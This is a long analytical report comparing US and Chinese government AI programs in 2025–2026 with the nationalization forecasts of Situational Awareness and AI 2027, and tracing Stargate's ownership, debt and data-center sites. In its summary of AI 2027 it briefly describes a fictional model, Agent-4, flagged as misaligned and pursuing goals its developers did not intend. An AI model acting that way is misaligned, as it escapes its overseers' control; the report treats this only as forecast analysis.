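# Government AI mobilization in 2025 compared with what AGI scenarios assumed

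## What counts as government mobilization of AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people do. Several well-known forecasts from 2024 and 2025 assumed that governments would take charge of building it by about 2027 or 2028, by merging companies, pooling computers or setting up secure national projects. Since 2025 the United States and China have both launched large AI programs. The programs' names and budgets don't reliably show whether they resemble what the forecasts described, because a government can spend heavily on an industry without directing it, and some ways of directing an industry require almost no spending.

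### Developers, chips and gigawatts

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tracks the five largest: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They compete for researchers and for compute, the specialized computing capacity they use to train models, run experiments and answer users' requests. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to one of the scenarios, Dean (2025) calls compute one of the key inputs to AI progress. It is probably also the easiest input for a government to obtain, because the chips are in buildings with known addresses and use enough electricity for a grid operator to notice.

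Chips vary a good deal in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the processing performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI takes the H100's peak rate of 8-bit operations, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ per second, and divides by it:

H100e = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

A chip in Nvidia's newer GB200 systems equals about 2.5 H100e, and Amazon's Trainium2 chip about 0.66. Dean's version of the unit multiplies the same rate by the eight bits, which gives roughly 15,800 points of "total processing performance" per H100. Both versions measure a chip's theoretical performance and are best suited to training models. To estimate how many AI systems a company could run at once, Dean uses memory bandwidth instead.

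Data-center capacity is measured in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power. The city of San Diego draws about 0.8 GW on average. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, could draw about 1.04 GW in November 2026. That figure is the site's operating capacity, the power it can draw today. Planned capacity is the power a site will draw if its developer finishes everything planned.

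Gigawatts convert only roughly to compute. One gigawatt runs about 690,000 H100s or, on Epoch AI's figures, GB200 systems equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s (H100e). The conversion also depends on whether the gigawatt covers only the computing equipment ("IT power") or the cooling and lighting too. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that a whole facility needs 1.2 times its IT power at peak for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times for most others. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 GW for the end of 2025 without specifying which it meant. Epoch AI thinks the figure is most likely IT power and converts it to 1.74 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. If OpenAI meant whole facilities, the estimate falls to just over a million.

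### Three words that people run together

The US armed forces' *Joint Mobilization Planning* (2010) defines mobilization as assembling and organizing a country's resources to serve national goals during a war or another emergency. *What It Takes to Mobilize for War* (Harrison, 2026) distinguishes deploying existing forces from strategic mobilization, which is a surge in spending, personnel and weapons production. This report adapts the second sense to AI, where mobilization means government action that brings more money, electricity, land, chips or people to AI than would otherwise go there.

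The last clause of that definition excludes a great deal. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes the data-center boom as one of the largest peacetime industrial mobilizations in history, and puts this year's spending by the biggest US technology companies at about $670 billion. Most of that is private capital invested for profit, which counts as government mobilization only to the extent that government action made the spending larger or faster.

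The definition also includes measures that cost the treasury very little. In a financial model of a 100-megawatt US data center with a life-cycle value of roughly $10 billion, a year's delay reduces that value by about $550 million, while losing typical state tax incentives reduces it by $338 million. On these numbers, a permitting reform that saved a year would add more value to the project than the tax incentives.

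Centralization is the concentration of AI computers, researchers or decisions in fewer hands, public or private. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) treats it as several projects becoming one. The paper considers closeness to government separately, but argues that a single project would probably be closer to the state than any one of several would be, because officials have limited attention and there is only one president.

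Mobilization and centralization can each happen without the other. Most US states exempt data-center equipment from sales tax, as Epoch AI notes in its model of data-center costs. Thousands of firms could claim such a subsidy and build more because of it, while each kept control of its own computers and decisions. Centralization can also happen by private agreement, as when xAI's absorption into SpaceX put an AI developer and a rocket company under one management. That is a mild case because SpaceX was not a rival frontier developer, and a merger of two such developers would concentrate far more. Ordinary buying can also centralize AI compute. By Epoch AI's count, five large technology companies raised their share of the world's total from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025.

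Nationalization is state ownership of AI companies, or state direction so complete that it has the same effect. Many writers use the word more broadly. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* counts equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships as "soft" nationalization. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in June 2026, describes a continuum from government visibility into what companies are doing to outright seizure, and concludes that soft nationalization is already under way in the United States. The broader usage has some merit, since a state can gain a lot of power over a company without buying a share. But a term that covers everything from safety tests to expropriation doesn't help in deciding whether a forecast of expropriation came true.

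The narrower definition must also cover cases where company ownership doesn't change. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a government project that uses so much of the available compute that nobody else can train a frontier model, which amounts to a ban and could have much the same result as nationalization. By contrast, a state project that runs alongside private ones counts as mobilization, however large it grows. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists an independent government project, the nationalization of developers and a public-private partnership as separate options.

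### Five questions and their grades

Labels like these hide differences that matter, so it helps to take each measure apart and grade the state's role on five points.

| Question | None | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Companies and their investors carry the whole cost | Public money, tax relief or a state guarantee carries part of it | The state carries all of it, losses included |
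| Who owns the computers? | Private companies | The state owns some of the machines, or a minority stake in their owner | State bodies, or companies under state control, own them all |
| Who decides their use? | The companies, within laws that bind the whole industry | The state reserves part of the capacity or can veto particular uses | The state sets priorities for all of the capacity |
| Is research pooled? | Each developer keeps its staff, methods and models to itself | Developers share some data, tests or staff but go on competing | Former rivals work in one organization and see each other's results |
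| What can the state compel? | Nothing beyond what any business must do | Specific acts, such as reporting, testing or serving government orders first | A halt to training, the surrender of models, or a merger |

On the first question, a grade of "partial" covers everything from a small tax exemption to a grant for 90% of the cost, so the grade needs a figure beside it wherever one exists.

Ownership is harder to determine because states often hold companies through other companies. The OECD counts a company as state-owned if the state holds a majority of the voting shares or an equivalent degree of control, as quoted in Open Ownership's *Defining and capturing data on the ownership and control of state-owned enterprises*. The UN Statistics Division, in a draft chapter for the 2025 standard on national accounts, adds that the holdings of all public bodies should be summed, so a company is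 state-owned if five state funds each hold 11 percent. Owning the land does not count, so a data center on leased federal land is rated "none" for ownership if the tenant owns the machines.

AI companies often don't own the computers they use. SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic rely on, so a government that bought every share in OpenAI would acquire rental contracts but few computers.

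The UN draft's definition of control is workable for decisions about use. A government controls a corporation if it can determine the corporation's general policy, even if it doesn't run daily operations or overrule scientific judgments. A ministry that sets a computing center's research priorities and leaves the experiments to scientists has full control of the center. A "golden share", which gives a government special rights such as a veto over the sale of assets, does not establish control by itself. If those rights would let the government set general policy in particular circumstances, the company counts as public under the draft from the date those circumstances exist. In general, though, a company's status depends on the power a government has under normal conditions, not on what it could do in a war or a natural disaster. Emergency powers therefore belong under the fifth question,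 as something the state could do.

Developers count as pooled if researchers who used to compete can now see each other's methods and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Common ownership is not enough, because a state could buy two developers and keep them apart. Forethought also points out that teams inside a single project might still race one another.

Compulsion is the hardest of the five to grade. This report grades it by the government's legal power to compel, whether or not the government has used that power. The US executive order of June 2026 that invites developers to give the government early access to new models gets "none", because participation is voluntary. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives believe the government now expects such access, and pressure of that kind deserves mention next to the grade. This rule will understate state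 power most in China, where, according to the same article, officials steer companies through procurement, compute allocation and administrative guidance and seldom need to seize anything.

### Where the familiar policies fall

| Policy | Pays | Owns computers | Decides use | Pools research | Compels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | None | None | None | None | Partial |
| Procurement | Partial | None | None, or partial if the state reserves capacity | None | None |
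| Subsidy | Partial | None | None, unless conditions come with the money | None | None |
| Joint venture | Partial | Partial | Partial | None or partial | None |
| Nationalization | Varies | Full, if the company owned its machines | Full | Varies | Full |

These are typical cases, and each policy can turn into something stronger. Under the UN draft, a law that binds a whole industry is not control of any one company in it unless the rules are so tight that they effectively dictate how the company does business. A buyer that takes everything a company sells has clear scope to dominate it, but having even a minority of private customers usually implies that the company still decides for itself. With loans, the warning signs are conditions harsher than a bank would set for a healthy borrower, or a government that is the only willing lender.

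"Joint venture" has a stricter meaning than "partnership", a term common in press releases. The UN draft defines a joint venture as a separate unit with its own accounts, over which the parties legally share control. A company that appears with officials at an announcement and then builds with its own money has not entered a joint venture with the government.

Two entries in the nationalization row vary, because a profitable company can still fund itself after the state takes it over, and the state need not merge it with anything else. A case counts as nationalization if the state controls the developer, or if the case gets the highest rating for both use and compulsion, regardless of who owns the shares. The rows are not a ranking, since a regulator with no budget may be able to compel more than a ministry with billions in a joint venture.

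### Which evidence to trust

Announcements usually give a sum of money or a number of gigawatts, and neither is strong evidence on its own. A sum may cover many years or include money that companies would have spent anyway. It can be checked for consistency with the announced capacity, but this doesn't show whether anyone has raised the money. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a gigawatt of IT power at about $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networks, so $100 billion would pay for about 2.6 GW.

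Plans for data center sites also slip. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025, after construction had started. In June 2025, the European Commission received seventy-six nonbinding expressions of interest in its AI "gigafactories". That same month, OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Abilene was running about 100,000 chips by December. Construction of the gigafactories had not begun when they wrote in June 2026.

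Chips that have been sold may not be running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those H100 equivalents were in operation if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two.

Operating capacity is better evidence because outsiders can look for it. Epoch AI estimates a data center's IT power from the cooling units visible in satellite images, and expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. That margin is wide for a single site but small compared with the difference between a data center that was built and one that was only planned. Capacity is not the same as use, and Epoch AI's cost model assumes that a typical large data center runs at 71 percent of its capacity.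 Money already spent is also good evidence of the size of an effort, but not of who caused it.

The evidence for what a state can compel is the text of laws and orders in force, which can be short-lived. A 2023 US executive order required developers of large models to share safety-test results with the government. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* calls it "the only binding regulation specifically targeting frontier AI development" at the federal level, but the next administration revoked it. Draft bills are weaker evidence because they give the government no power. One from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligent AI, which the Cairo Review takes as an early sign of contingency planning.

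## What the scenarios assumed governments would do

Two forecasts probably did the most to spread the idea that governments would take charge of AGI. The first was *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Its chapter *IV. The Project* predicts "some form of government AGI project" in the United States by 2027 or 2028. The second, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), came out ten months later and follows the American and Chinese governments through a fictional race to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The two forecasts agree on much of what would draw the US government in, but they agree much less on what it would then do.

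### The Project

Aschenbrenner expected private industry to prompt the government effort, which he calls "The Project". In 2025 or 2026, AI would bring big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and outdo people with PhDs at raw problem-solving. By 2027 or 2028, models trained on computers costing over $100 billion would start to do software engineering and other office work. Scientists, executives and officials would gradually come to agree that AGI was close, and at some point an AI system would do something frightening in public.

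Aschenbrenner expected Washington's mood to turn "somber" around 2026 or 2027, and people in the Pentagon and Congress to start asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Then, within a short time, the leading AI companies would merge, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and the United States would form a coalition with other democracies. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site while construction crews built a trillion-dollar computing cluster at record speed. He dated the start of this effort to "late 26/27/28". He expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, to be under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030.

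He did not think this required literal nationalization, by which he meant something like AI researchers working for the military, though he allowed that it might come to that. He mainly expected something closer to defense contracting. The Pentagon would deal with AI companies roughly as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture of cloud companies, AI developers and the government. The companies would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), which he compared to the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Once the danger had passed, they could sell civilian versions of what they had built, as Boeing did when it turned its work on bombers into the 707 airliner. He noted that this would be an unusually private arrangement for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess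 a finished one.

The comparison with Boeing makes The Project sound looser than the rest of the chapter does. Boeing's own managers run the company, whereas in Situational Awareness the government is "at the helm", a chain of command decides what happens to superintelligence, and researchers accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Because the government would set general policy, The Project would probably count as nationalization under the definition in the previous section. It would rate "full" for pooled research and for decisions about use. Aschenbrenner doesn't say who would own the cluster. He also names no law that would make a reluctant company join, which is a large gap because his forecast depends on rivals merging.

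Much of Aschenbrenner's case for expecting the government to step in is that it would need to. He doubted that any private company could protect its models from the full effort of Chinese intelligence. He thought that no chief executive should command what would be, at first, the world's most powerful weapon. He also expected that Western developers might have to give up part of their lead to work on safety, and that competition would stop them from doing so on their own. He could be right about all of this and the government might still not act, yet he insists that his main claim is a prediction rather than a recommendation.

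He bases that claim on two precedents. In February 2020 most American officials were playing down Covid, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. The atomic bomb took longer. Einstein's letter to the president in 1939 led to a committee and about $6,000 for Enrico Fermi's research, and the full effort began only in December 1941. These cases are decent evidence that Washington can ignore a threat for a long time and then move very fast, but weaker evidence about the form its response would take. Pandemic funding didn't lead the drug companies to merge, and several of them developed competing vaccines.

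Aschenbrenner expected the government to be late and clumsy, and he acknowledged leaving out much of the detail, which he called "a story for another day". His central claim is also vague, because he predicted only "some form of" government AGI project, and a generous reader could count a large Pentagon contract as one. His predictions of the merger, the trillions from Congress and the secure site are much more specific, so they are the better test.

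### China nationalizes first

Kokotajlo and colleagues risked being more specific. They invented a leading American developer, OpenBrain, and a leading Chinese one, DeepCent, and dated most events to the month. The scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They say they aimed for predictive accuracy, but they consider their account of 2025 and 2026 much better grounded than what follows. In a note added to the web version in November 2025, they explain that when they published, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

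The most complete government takeover in *AI 2027* happens in China. By mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain and short of chips, partly because of US export controls and partly because the Chinese state has given AI companies little support. China's leader has long preferred manufacturing and distrusted software companies, but he gives in to hawks in the Communist Party and begins "the nationalization of Chinese AI research". At first the companies share only ideas. By the end of 2026 they are sharing model weights and dividing tasks among their data centers, and by about mid-2027 the best researchers have joined a collective led by DeepCent.

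The state also concentrates computing hardware at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, where it sets up a Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) with a huge data center and guarded housing and offices for researchers who will move there later. At this stage, almost 50 percent of China's AI compute is used by the DeepCent collective, regardless of where the machines are, and over 80 percent of newly acquired chips go to the CDZ. According to a footnote, neither figure is 100 percent because much of the existing compute runs things like social media recommendations or sits in small, scattered clusters, and some companies with large chip orders don't want to give the national effort everything they have. The CDZ's share of new chips passes 90 percent by the end of 2026, and by February 2027 the site holds 40 percent of the country's AI compute.

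A short summary on the AI 2027 website goes further than the full scenario. In the summary, all new chips go to the CDZ, which alone has 10 percent of the world's AI compute. In the full scenario, China as a whole has 10 percent in August 2027, with about three-fifths of that at the CDZ. The full text is the better version to check against events because its forecast is more detailed and easier to satisfy.

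Some companies hold back chips, which suggests that this nationalization starts as state direction rather than ownership. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't specify who pays for the CDZ, whether the state buys any shares or what legal power it uses. Presumably they thought a Chinese company would comply without much legal argument. Even so, the case meets the narrow definition of nationalization by mid-2027, when former rivals work in one organization on goals the state has set. The state also gives DeepCent a model it could not have bought, when Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model, in February 2027. DeepCent starts using it to speed up its own research.

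### The US government works through a contract

In the same scenario, the United States government gets its influence from a contract and keeps adding terms to it. It never makes a single decision like the Chinese leader's.

In *AI 2027*, the Department of Defense hires OpenBrain in late 2026 for cyber work, data analysis and research. A footnote describes the contract as an "other transaction" agreement, which avoids many of the usual procurement rules, with a DX rating, which puts its orders ahead of lower-rated ones. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that they are "not at all confident" in this mechanism and chose it to be concrete. In the PDF the department "quietly begins contracting" OpenBrain directly, while in the web version it "quietly but significantly begins scaling up" such contracting. A contract signed in 2025 would make the PDF's date too late, but the web version allows for earlier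 contracts and predicts that they will grow.

*AI 2027* assumes that only about 50 officials know what Agent-2 can do in January 2027. The next month, OpenBrain presents it to the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the government's AI Safety Institute. The officials care most about hacking. Agent-2 is a little worse than the best human hackers, but it can run as thousands of copies at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's priority list. Someone raises the possibility of nationalizing OpenBrain, but other cabinet officials call that premature. A staffer writes a memo with options up to full nationalization, but the president listens to technology executives who warn that it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". He only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract.

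Then China steals the weights. The White House responds by adding military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team, and the president authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent. By May, he and his advisers think AGI is probably imminent, and the contract requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to have a security clearance within two months. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners and people with suspect politics. It does the same to some employees who sympathize with AI safety concerns, because it fears they might become whistleblowers. Competing American companies adopt some of these measures.

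According to a footnote, OpenBrain accepts all this partly because the executive branch is about the only body that could stop it, since Congress and the courts are too slow and know too little. The White House can also help the company with permits, security and the preemption of state laws, and perhaps by slowing down competitors.

By August 2027 AI systems are doing most of the work of AI research, and the government goes beyond contract terms. It wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and orders the company to cut back its internet connections. Officials also draw up a plan to use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president put national defense orders first and allocate materials and services. The government would take the data centers of OpenBrain's American competitors and give them to OpenBrain, but only if something threatened America's lead. AI 2027 warns in a footnote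 of "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the competitors' chief executives resist.

In October, a whistleblower leaks a memo to the *New York Times* in which safety researchers report signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House amends the contract again to create an Oversight Committee, on which several government employees sit alongside OpenBrain's leaders. The White House considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, as an owner could, but backs off after OpenBrain's staff protest. The government now shares in managing the company, but on the five questions, the state's role in decisions and compulsion are both still "partial".

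### Only one ending merges the American companies

The scenario's ending depends on whether the Oversight Committee votes to let OpenBrain keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. The US government brings OpenBrain's systems into the military and the civil service and comes to depend on their advice. The government never merges OpenBrain with the other American developers.

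In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains a replacement whose reasoning people can read. The replacement is safer but much weaker. It speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with about 70 for Agent-4. DeepCent is catching up, and in November 2027 the president looks for a way to protect the American lead.

The president's solution is the closest thing in AI 2027 to The Project. He uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the AGI programs of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 percent. Another 20 percent stays elsewhere in the United States, in clusters that are too small, too busy or too hard to secure. The scenario calls this "soft nationalization", and it depends on consent. The companies' leaders agree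 not to sue and accept token payments for their computers, and in return they and much of their staff join OpenBrain. The act therefore formalizes a private deal, and the scenario does not show that the law would be strong enough without one.

The new Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. The full committee must approve any change to the written rules that govern the AI's behavior. It is hard to say whether this is strictly nationalization, because research is fully pooled and the government has closed down several competitors, but executives still hold about half the seats. The president is "overseeing" the arrangement, which probably gives the state more control than the executives.

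The American merger happens only in the slowdown ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely path from the same starting point to an outcome in which people stay in control. They recommend neither. Their best guess about the United States was therefore a private company with a defense contract and some government officials involved. If no American merger takes place by the end of 2028, that will be strong evidence against Aschenbrenner's forecast but very little against theirs.

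The two scenarios also differ on funding, allies and timing. Aschenbrenner expected Congress to pay, while in *AI 2027* OpenBrain builds its computers mostly with private money and Congress mainly holds hearings. Aschenbrenner hoped for a coalition of democracies. In *AI 2027* the United States keeps its allies in the dark, and Britain learns nothing because OpenBrain's promise to share models before deployment covers only public releases. Aschenbrenner's Project is supposed to be running before the intelligence explosion begins, whereas OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027 and the Oversight Committee first meets seven months later. Aschenbrenner had considered the possibility of such a late intervention and thought the government would then face far more chaos.

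### The events that would make governments act

In both forecasts, governments act in response to earlier events, most of which fall into a few groups.

- AI does a large share of skilled work. Aschenbrenner had in mind software engineering and other office jobs. In *AI 2027* the automation of AI research itself shakes the White House, in August 2027. A research speedup of two or three times had been easy to dismiss.
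- An AI system shows an alarming ability. Both forecasts mention hacking and help with biological weapons.
- Chinese spies get into an American developer. Aschenbrenner thought the discovery was "fairly likely" to be a major factor in the final decision. In *AI 2027* the spies take the weights of a whole model.
- A foreign competitor gets too close or too far ahead. China's fear of falling behind starts its nationalization, and DeepCent's progress leads to the American merger in the slowdown ending.
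- Leading scientists, executives and officials agree that AGI is near. This is central for Aschenbrenner, who saw it as the step that finally moved the US government to build the atomic bomb.
- The public learns that a company may have lost control of its AI. Only *AI 2027* has this trigger, which it combines with anger about jobs and official worries about the power of a private company.

In *AI 2027*, the government's response depends on what has happened. If AI has only become capable of hacking, the government adds some new contract terms. After a theft, soldiers and intelligence officers join the AI company's security team. Officials gain a role in management only if there is also a public scandal. Aschenbrenner expects a more abrupt change, in which the government neglects AI for a long time and then rushes to respond.

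The triggers also affect how to interpret a missed date. If 2028 ends with no government project and no AI system has automated research or frightened the Pentagon, Aschenbrenner was wrong about the technology, and his view of governments remains untested. If those things have happened and Washington still hasn't acted, he was wrong about governments, and that error would be more informative for anyone trying to predict what states will do next.

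Some of this would be hard to observe. A company might keep a theft secret, and a cabinet could discuss nationalization in secret, so it may never be possible to check the deferred decision of February 2027. A clearance requirement would be hard to hide for long because it would affect thousands of employees. An act of Congress that spent trillions of dollars would be public from the start.

### Calls for a project, and later scenarios

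Other documents from these years recommend a role for the state. It makes sense to treat them separately from forecasts, because they weren't wrong about the future if nobody adopted their proposals.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, is mainly about security. It says that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier developer in the United States and that the country can't let this continue. It mentions growing calls for the government to help secure AI research. The boldest came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". The report also warns that such a project would be hard to set up and protect. Espionage is a reason for extensive state control over buildings, staff and secrets, but it's a weaker reason to merge companies,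 since the government could impose the same security on each one.

CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios from a European think tank, treats centralization as an open question. It charts each scenario by the speed of AI progress and the concentration of advanced AI development. In one scenario, "The Plateau", a shortage of training data limits progress by 2026 and American investment stalls. By 2027 the most interesting work is on small, cheap models that run locally. In such a world, most of Aschenbrenner's triggers would never occur, and a national project would have little to do.

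Two years after Aschenbrenner's essays, as AI progress was speeding up, the developer Anthropic published *2028* (2026), which describes two scenarios for the year by which he had expected The Project to be under way. It predicts that "transformative" AI will have arrived by then. In the first scenario, the United States and its allies have a commanding lead that could be 12 to 24 months. In the second, Chinese companies have caught up or overtaken them. Government policy determines which scenario happens, but the policies are modest compared with a Manhattan Project. The paper recommends tighter export controls on chips, action against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) and faster adoption of AI in democracies. None of these would change who owns or runs an American developer. On the five questions, they would rate "none" for ownership and pooling, and "partial"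 at most for compulsion.

The paper is advocacy, and its two futures are meant to show what happens if policymakers follow its advice and if they don't. Anthropic also has an interest in the subject, because a national project would absorb companies like itself and export controls hold back its Chinese competitors. It is still striking that a frontier developer's scenario for 2028, written in May 2026, has separate companies competing in both countries. The paper describes Chinese developers as under the Communist Party's "jurisdiction and control" and credits Beijing with spending tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips, but it refers to the developers as several firms with their own executives and business problems.

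The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has since proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, Axios reported in July 2026. The plan would slow research, force developers to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries. It would require a great deal of government compulsion, probably more than the contract terms in *AI 2027*, but it would reduce centralization, which increases in the scenario.

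The table lists only steps that one of the two forecasts predicted, roughly in order of date.

| Forecast | Actor | Step | Date | Trigger | Degree of state control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | China | Companies share research; most new chips go to the CDZ | Mid-2026 | Fear of falling behind the United States | State direction, with research fully pooled by about mid-2027 |
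| Kokotajlo and colleagues | United States | Pentagon contracts with the leading developer begin (PDF) or grow (web) | Late 2026 | None named | The state is a customer |
| Situational Awareness | United States | Officials debate a Manhattan Project for AGI | 2026–2027 | Leaps in ability; a frightening demonstration | None yet |
| Situational Awareness | United States | Companies merge, Congress spends trillions, researchers move to a secure site | Late 2026–2028 | Agreement that AGI is close; perhaps the exposure of Chinese spying | The government leads, through contracts or a joint venture |
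| Kokotajlo and colleagues | United States | President defers nationalization and adds security terms | February 2027 | Hacking ability close to that of the best humans | Conditions in a contract |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | United States | Military and intelligence staff join the developer's security team | February 2027 | Theft of model weights | Partial control of security |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | United States | Staff who work on the models need clearances | May 2027 | Belief that AGI is imminent; leaking secrets | A say in who works on the models |
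| Kokotajlo and colleagues | United States | Wiretaps; a plan to seize competitors' data centers under the DPA | August 2027 | AI systems dominate AI research | Surveillance of staff, with seizure in reserve |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | United States | Officials join an Oversight Committee | October 2027 | Leaked evidence of misalignment; public backlash | Joint management |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending only | United States | Five competitors close their AGI programs and sell most of their compute to the leader | November 2027 | A shrinking lead over China | Executives and officials share control under the president |

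## Stargate, a private buildout announced at the White House

On January 21, 2025, President Trump announced Stargate at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The new company would spend $500 billion over four years on data centers for OpenAI. It looked a little like the joint venture Aschenbrenner had imagined for The Project, because it involved a cloud company and an AI developer, the president announced it, and OpenAI promised it would give America and its allies "a strategic capability" for national security. But the government was not a party to the venture.

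### What the partners and the president brought

Stargate's founders named four equity investors: OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. SoftBank was responsible for financing and OpenAI for operations. The Information reported that week that SoftBank and OpenAI each planned to invest about $19 billion, which would have left most of the $500 billion to lenders and later investors. Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified*, asked whether SoftBank had the capital even for this first part. They noted that Elon Musk, who runs a competing developer, said SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion.

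MGX complicates the description of Stargate as private. Abu Dhabi set up the firm in 2024 with its sovereign wealth fund Mubadala as a founding partner, and the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser is its chairman. Any money MGX put into Stargate was at least partly a foreign state's money. The founders didn't disclose the size of its stake, and MGX is not known to build, own or use the computers at any of the US sites. It has also invested in OpenAI and its competitor xAI, which looks more like diversification than an attempt to direct the industry. Abu Dhabi may have wanted influence as well as profit, since it needed Washington's permission to buy advanced American chips. In either case, MGX's minority stake gives the United States no control over Stargate.

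In January 2025, the US government contributed the venue, the president's endorsement and his offer to use emergency declarations to help the companies get electricity. He announced no federal money. Work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had already begun and had not needed a presidential decision. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), workers began clearing land there around the end of May 2024, and the site's first substation dates from 2022. BeBeez describes OpenAI as "piggybacking" on an existing project.

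The endorsement may still have helped companies trying to raise hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI (2025) credited Trump's policies with speeding up Stargate and attracting partners, though a company that depends on federal goodwill has good reason to say so. None of the seven US sites that carry the Stargate name appears to have received a federal grant, loan or guarantee.

### Who builds, who borrows and who owns the chips

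At Abilene, Lancium owns the land and leases it to Crusoe, which builds the data centers. Oracle rents the buildings and fills them with Nvidia chips that it owns, and OpenAI pays Oracle to use them. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* also lists Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure as financial partners.

Companies borrow at several of these levels. Lancium raised $600 million of debt in October 2025, according to BeBeez. Oracle, which has to buy the chips before OpenAI pays to use them, sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025 and later announced plans to raise another $45 to $50 billion in debt and equity during 2026. Much of this borrowing depends on OpenAI's promise to pay. Its agreement with Oracle covers up to 4.5 GW and is worth more than $300 billion over five years. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle, the developers and their lenders would take the first losses.

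The arrangement is similar at the other sites, with different builders. The owners and planned capacities below come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), an April 2026 survey of the sites. The capacities include cooling and other overhead. The last column also draws on later updates.

| Site | Builder | Owner of the chips | Planned capacity | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.2 GW | Six of eight buildings delivered by September 2026, the rest probably running by November |
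| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 GW | Under construction in October 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 2.2 GW | Under construction in September 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy, a SoftBank company | SoftBank | 1.2 GW | First building framed and partly roofed in March 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW | Foundations in early 2026 |
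| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW | Foundations in March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | SoftBank | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared by February 2026 |

OpenAI is the user at all seven and owns the chips at none of them.

### Ten gigawatts under contract

The partners had promised to spend $100 billion almost immediately. But in June 2025, Oracle's chief executive, Safra Katz, told investors that the venture was "not formed yet". The technology writer Siegler quotes a July *Wall Street Journal* report that SoftBank and OpenAI disagreed about where to build, including how much to use sites tied to SB Energy. They hoped to start on a scaled-down data center in Ohio by the end of the year.

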